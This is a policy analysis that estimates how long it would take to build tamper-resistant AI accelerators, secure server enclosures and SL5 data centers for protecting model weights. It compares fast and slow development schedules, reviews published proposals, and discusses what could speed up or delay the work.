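Within weeks, an owner could start keeping a list of accepted GPUs and stop sending failed cards out for repair, because neither step depends on the chip vendor. Tying a GPU's attestation report to its CVM requires new firmware from NVIDIA. If the H100 is a guide, this would take about a year, with several months of development and seven months between early access and general release.

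Thiergart and colleagues describe another change that would not need the vendor. The owner could limit the accelerator to a few large programs, after verifying that none of them can leak data alone or in combination. This would add work for the owner's engineers.

As NVIDIA's Ampere experiment shows, firmware can only use circuits that the chip already has, so no update will encrypt the H100's memory or add a tamper sensor to its package.

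### Boards, racks and enclosures

Petrie and Aarne estimate that a tamper-evident enclosure for existing accelerators could be ready in one to three years, with two to ten person-years of work. Five people could do ten person-years in two years, so a shortage of engineers shouldn't be the main obstacle. Proving that the enclosure works is likely to take longer than designing it, particularly if it has to erase secrets as well as show signs of tampering.

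The false-alarm test alone needs about a year. If 300 enclosures ran that long without a false alarm, the manufacturer could claim a rate of no more than one per enclosure every 100 years. A fleet of 1,000 servers might then have up to ten false alarms a year, which is tolerable if the owner only has to reload the model. The test servers can do ordinary work during the test.

If work began in January 2027, a fast project might spend nine months on design and prototypes, a year on attack and reliability testing, and three months on production and installation. The first protected servers would be running at the end of 2028. A slow project might need 15 months for the design, a year for testing, another year to correct a serious flaw and test again, and six months for production. It would finish in September 2030.

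### New silicon or memory

Memory encryption, glitch detectors, an identity key that isn't in fuses, and a shield on the back of the die can only be added in a new GPU design. If the encryption engine is in the GPU's memory controller, the vendor doesn't have to wait for HBM makers to redesign their memory.

Better encryption of host memory needs a new CPU, which is developed on its own schedule. Putting the whole server in an enclosure would protect the memory bus until that CPU is available, so the GPU project would not have to wait for it.

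The critical path, the sequence of steps that sets the earliest finishing date, is then:

architecture → design and verification → first chips → attack testing → production → installation

Much of the other work can be done while the chip is being developed. Firmware engineers can test their code on an emulator, a machine that imitates the unfinished chip. The enclosure team can use existing GPUs, and an outside laboratory can attack the enclosure and review the boot code. The owner can also prepare the building and the service that releases keys. But no one can test the glitch detector against a real voltage glitch until the first chips come back from the factory.

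### From January 2027 to working machines

Suppose that in January 2027 a vendor and an AI company agree to build an accelerator with encrypted memory and a hardened security processor, housed in a server enclosure that erases its secrets. The durations below are estimates.

| Step | Fast case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture definition | January to June 2027 | January to December 2027 |
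| Design and verification | July 2027 to June 2028 | January 2028 to September 2029 |
| First chips made and packaged | July to October 2028 | October 2029 to March 2030 |
| Chip and attack testing | November 2028 to April 2029 | April 2030 to March 2031 |
| Correction, new chips and second test | Not needed | April 2031 to September 2032 |
| Production and installation | May to October 2029 | October 2032 to June 2033 |
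| Total | 34 months | 78 months |

In the fast case, the vendor adapts the memory encryption it already has in the RTX PRO 6000, and the attackers find only flaws that firmware can fix. In the slow case, the attackers find a flaw that requires changing the silicon. The enclosure is ready before the chip in both cases, so it doesn't affect the finishing date.

NVIDIA's product schedule makes the fast case unlikely. Its March 2025 roadmap put Feynman, the generation after Rubin, in 2028. By January 2027 Feynman's architecture is probably fixed, so a new request would come as late as the one for the H100 did, and probably only small features would fit. Larger ones would have to wait for the next generation, which would arrive in about 2030 if NVIDIA keeps to a two-year cycle. A first installation in 2030 or 2031 seems more realistic than one in October 2029.

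A certificate would come even later. In the fast case, if validation began with the first chips and took as long as it did for the H100, it would finish in March 2031, 17 months after deployment. In the slow case, it would begin with the corrected chips and finish in August 2034.

### Published estimates and plans

Petrie and Aarne estimate that new silicon would take 3.7 to 7.9 years. This includes one to four years for the manufacturer to change all the leading accelerator designs, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for older accelerators to stop being useful for frontier development. The second range is based on Epoch AI's data on installed NVIDIA computing power and assumes that this power keeps growing as quickly as before. If growth slowed, perhaps because of an electricity shortage, older chips would stay useful for longer.

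The two researchers were estimating how long it would take to make treaties about AI development enforceable. A treaty has to account for older chips because a country could use them to cheat. A model's owner only needs enough protected machines for its own copies, so it doesn't have to wait for the rest of the world's accelerators to become obsolete. But the owner does have to protect every copy, including those it makes during training, and would have to keep them all in a guarded building until the new machines arrive.

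Without the replacement period, Petrie and Aarne's estimate is one to four years, shorter than the range in the worked example. One year seems possible only for a small, late addition like those in the H100. The worked example also includes attack testing, a possible silicon correction, and installation, which their estimate doesn't list separately.

Petrie and Aarne wanted their system ready by 2027, in time for the data centers that companies plan to build between 2025 and 2030. New silicon would have missed that date even if work had started when they wrote in April 2025. They therefore favored add-on parts for existing accelerators, such as a modified network card, and outlined a research program costing $10 million to $100 million. The program includes an open design for a trustworthy security processor, which would take an estimated 10 to 40 person-years.

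Thiergart and colleagues are targeting 2028 or 2029 for SL5, and they want AI companies to be able to implement it within six months of deciding to. Production and installation alone take six months in the fast case above, so a company would have to buy suitable accelerators before it decided that it needed SL5. The draft warns that vendors must design the security features into the silicon before tapeout, when the finished design goes to the factory, and that customers cannot influence a roadmap afterwards.

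The draft's main use case is protecting an AI company that is close to automating its own research, and it cites OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028. If OpenAI is right, a chip project that starts in 2027 will finish too late for the first ones. The protection available then would be guarded buildings, new procedures and perhaps the first enclosures.

In August 2026, RAND proposed purpose-built SL5 data centers that could open before any new accelerator is ready. The plan strictly separates each site's systems, partly with data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction. The owner would still have to trust the local government.

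Chip vendors have announced more encryption, such as Rubin's, but apparently no tamper-responding accelerator. According to VentureBeat, AMD is prioritizing open standards in its competing Helios rack. AI developers' positions are harder to judge. Thiergart and colleagues thank the head of security at OpenAI and a deputy head at Anthropic for their contributions, but say this doesn't imply endorsement. Neither company appears to have published a date for using tamper-responding accelerators.

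### What could shorten the path

Government help would save the most time if it included designs that already work. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes that the US government license or release some of its anti-tamper technology, which it has sometimes kept from industry because of its sensitivity. It also proposes that government agencies run sites where specialists can attack AI hardware, as part of an effort coordinated by the White House over two to three years. A laboratory that already had its equipment and staff could start testing the day the first chips arrived.

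However, the research goal in Nevo's proposal is well short of a finished product. He asks for at least Technology Readiness Level 5 out of 9, which means that the main components work together in a realistic test environment. The vendor would still have to design the production version, manufacture it and show that it is reliable.

*Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware Based Verification*, by Ammann and Dalrymple, and IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* also call for publicly backed research programs modeled on those of DARPA, the US defense research agency. Such funding could pay for several designs at once, or for early test chips, which would make the slow case less likely. It could do little to shorten the fast case, because it would not make wafers much faster to produce.

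A small dedicated fleet would also help, because its owner could pay more per machine, tolerate more false alarms and keep spares. Nevo suggests starting with pilot sites that only run trained models, before the government spends tens of billions of dollars on full-scale sites.

But designing a chip just for a small fleet would be too expensive. A leading-edge accelerator costs roughly $500 million to design, by a common industry estimate. That is $50,000 each if spread over 10,000 accelerators, more than the price of an H100, but $500 each over a million. The new circuits therefore have to be part of a chip that the vendor sells to everyone, even if only a few customers buy the enclosure. Google might find this easier than most AI developers because it designs its own accelerators and wouldn't have to persuade a supplier.

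Petrie and Aarne expect larger enclosures to take less time to develop because they don't have to fit closely around a particular accelerator. An enclosure built to standard rack dimensions might also work for the next generation of GPUs, with new cooling and shorter testing. A server enclosure is easier to monitor and repair, but an owner in a hurry might reasonably choose a rack enclosure.

Vendors could also save time by starting production before the attack tests end. In the fast case, this would bring deployment forward by about four months, but vendors would risk having to scrap the chips. Certifying the security controller separately, as NVIDIA is trying to do with the one in its Vera CPU, could save time later if several generations use the same controller.

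### What could lengthen it

A vendor may never start developing a tamper-resistant accelerator if too few customers ask for one. Petrie and Aarne gave tamper resistance a lower priority in their program because they expected companies to develop it commercially to protect model weights. Nevo disagrees, arguing that an AI company bears only a fraction of the harm if someone steals or sabotages its model, and that a company falls behind its competitors if it spends heavily on security and they don't. Nevo's argument looks stronger so far, since no vendor appears to have announced such a product in the year and a half after Petrie and Aarne wrote.

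VentureBeat cites a survey by the Confidential Computing Consortium and the research company IDC in which 18% of organizations were using confidential computing in production and 57% were running pilots. These customers may be satisfied with protection from software attacks, so the survey doesn't establish demand for tamper resistance. IAPS suggests a security standard for AI data centers that governments could then require in procurement and export rules. This would give vendors a reason to start developing tamper-resistant accelerators before ordinary customers asked for them.

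The need for repairs could force the enclosure team to start over, because a design that passes its attack tests may still fail in use if technicians have to open it every week to replace a fan or a cable. Petrie and Aarne's project would therefore begin with a study of how operators maintain AI data centers.

Supply could cause delays even after the design is finished. Accelerators compete for limited packaging capacity and HBM. A shield on the back of the die would add a packaging step, which the factory might need three to six months to test before production. Attack testing also destroys chips that the vendor could otherwise sell.

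Repeated failures in testing would cause the longest delays. A flaw in the chip's basic circuits adds about 18 months, with six months each for redesign, manufacture and another round of tests. A second such flaw would move the slow case from June 2033 to December 2034. Mistakes that affect only the wiring in the upper layers are quicker to correct. If the vendor has kept some half-finished wafers, the factory can add the new wiring to those in about two months instead of starting again.
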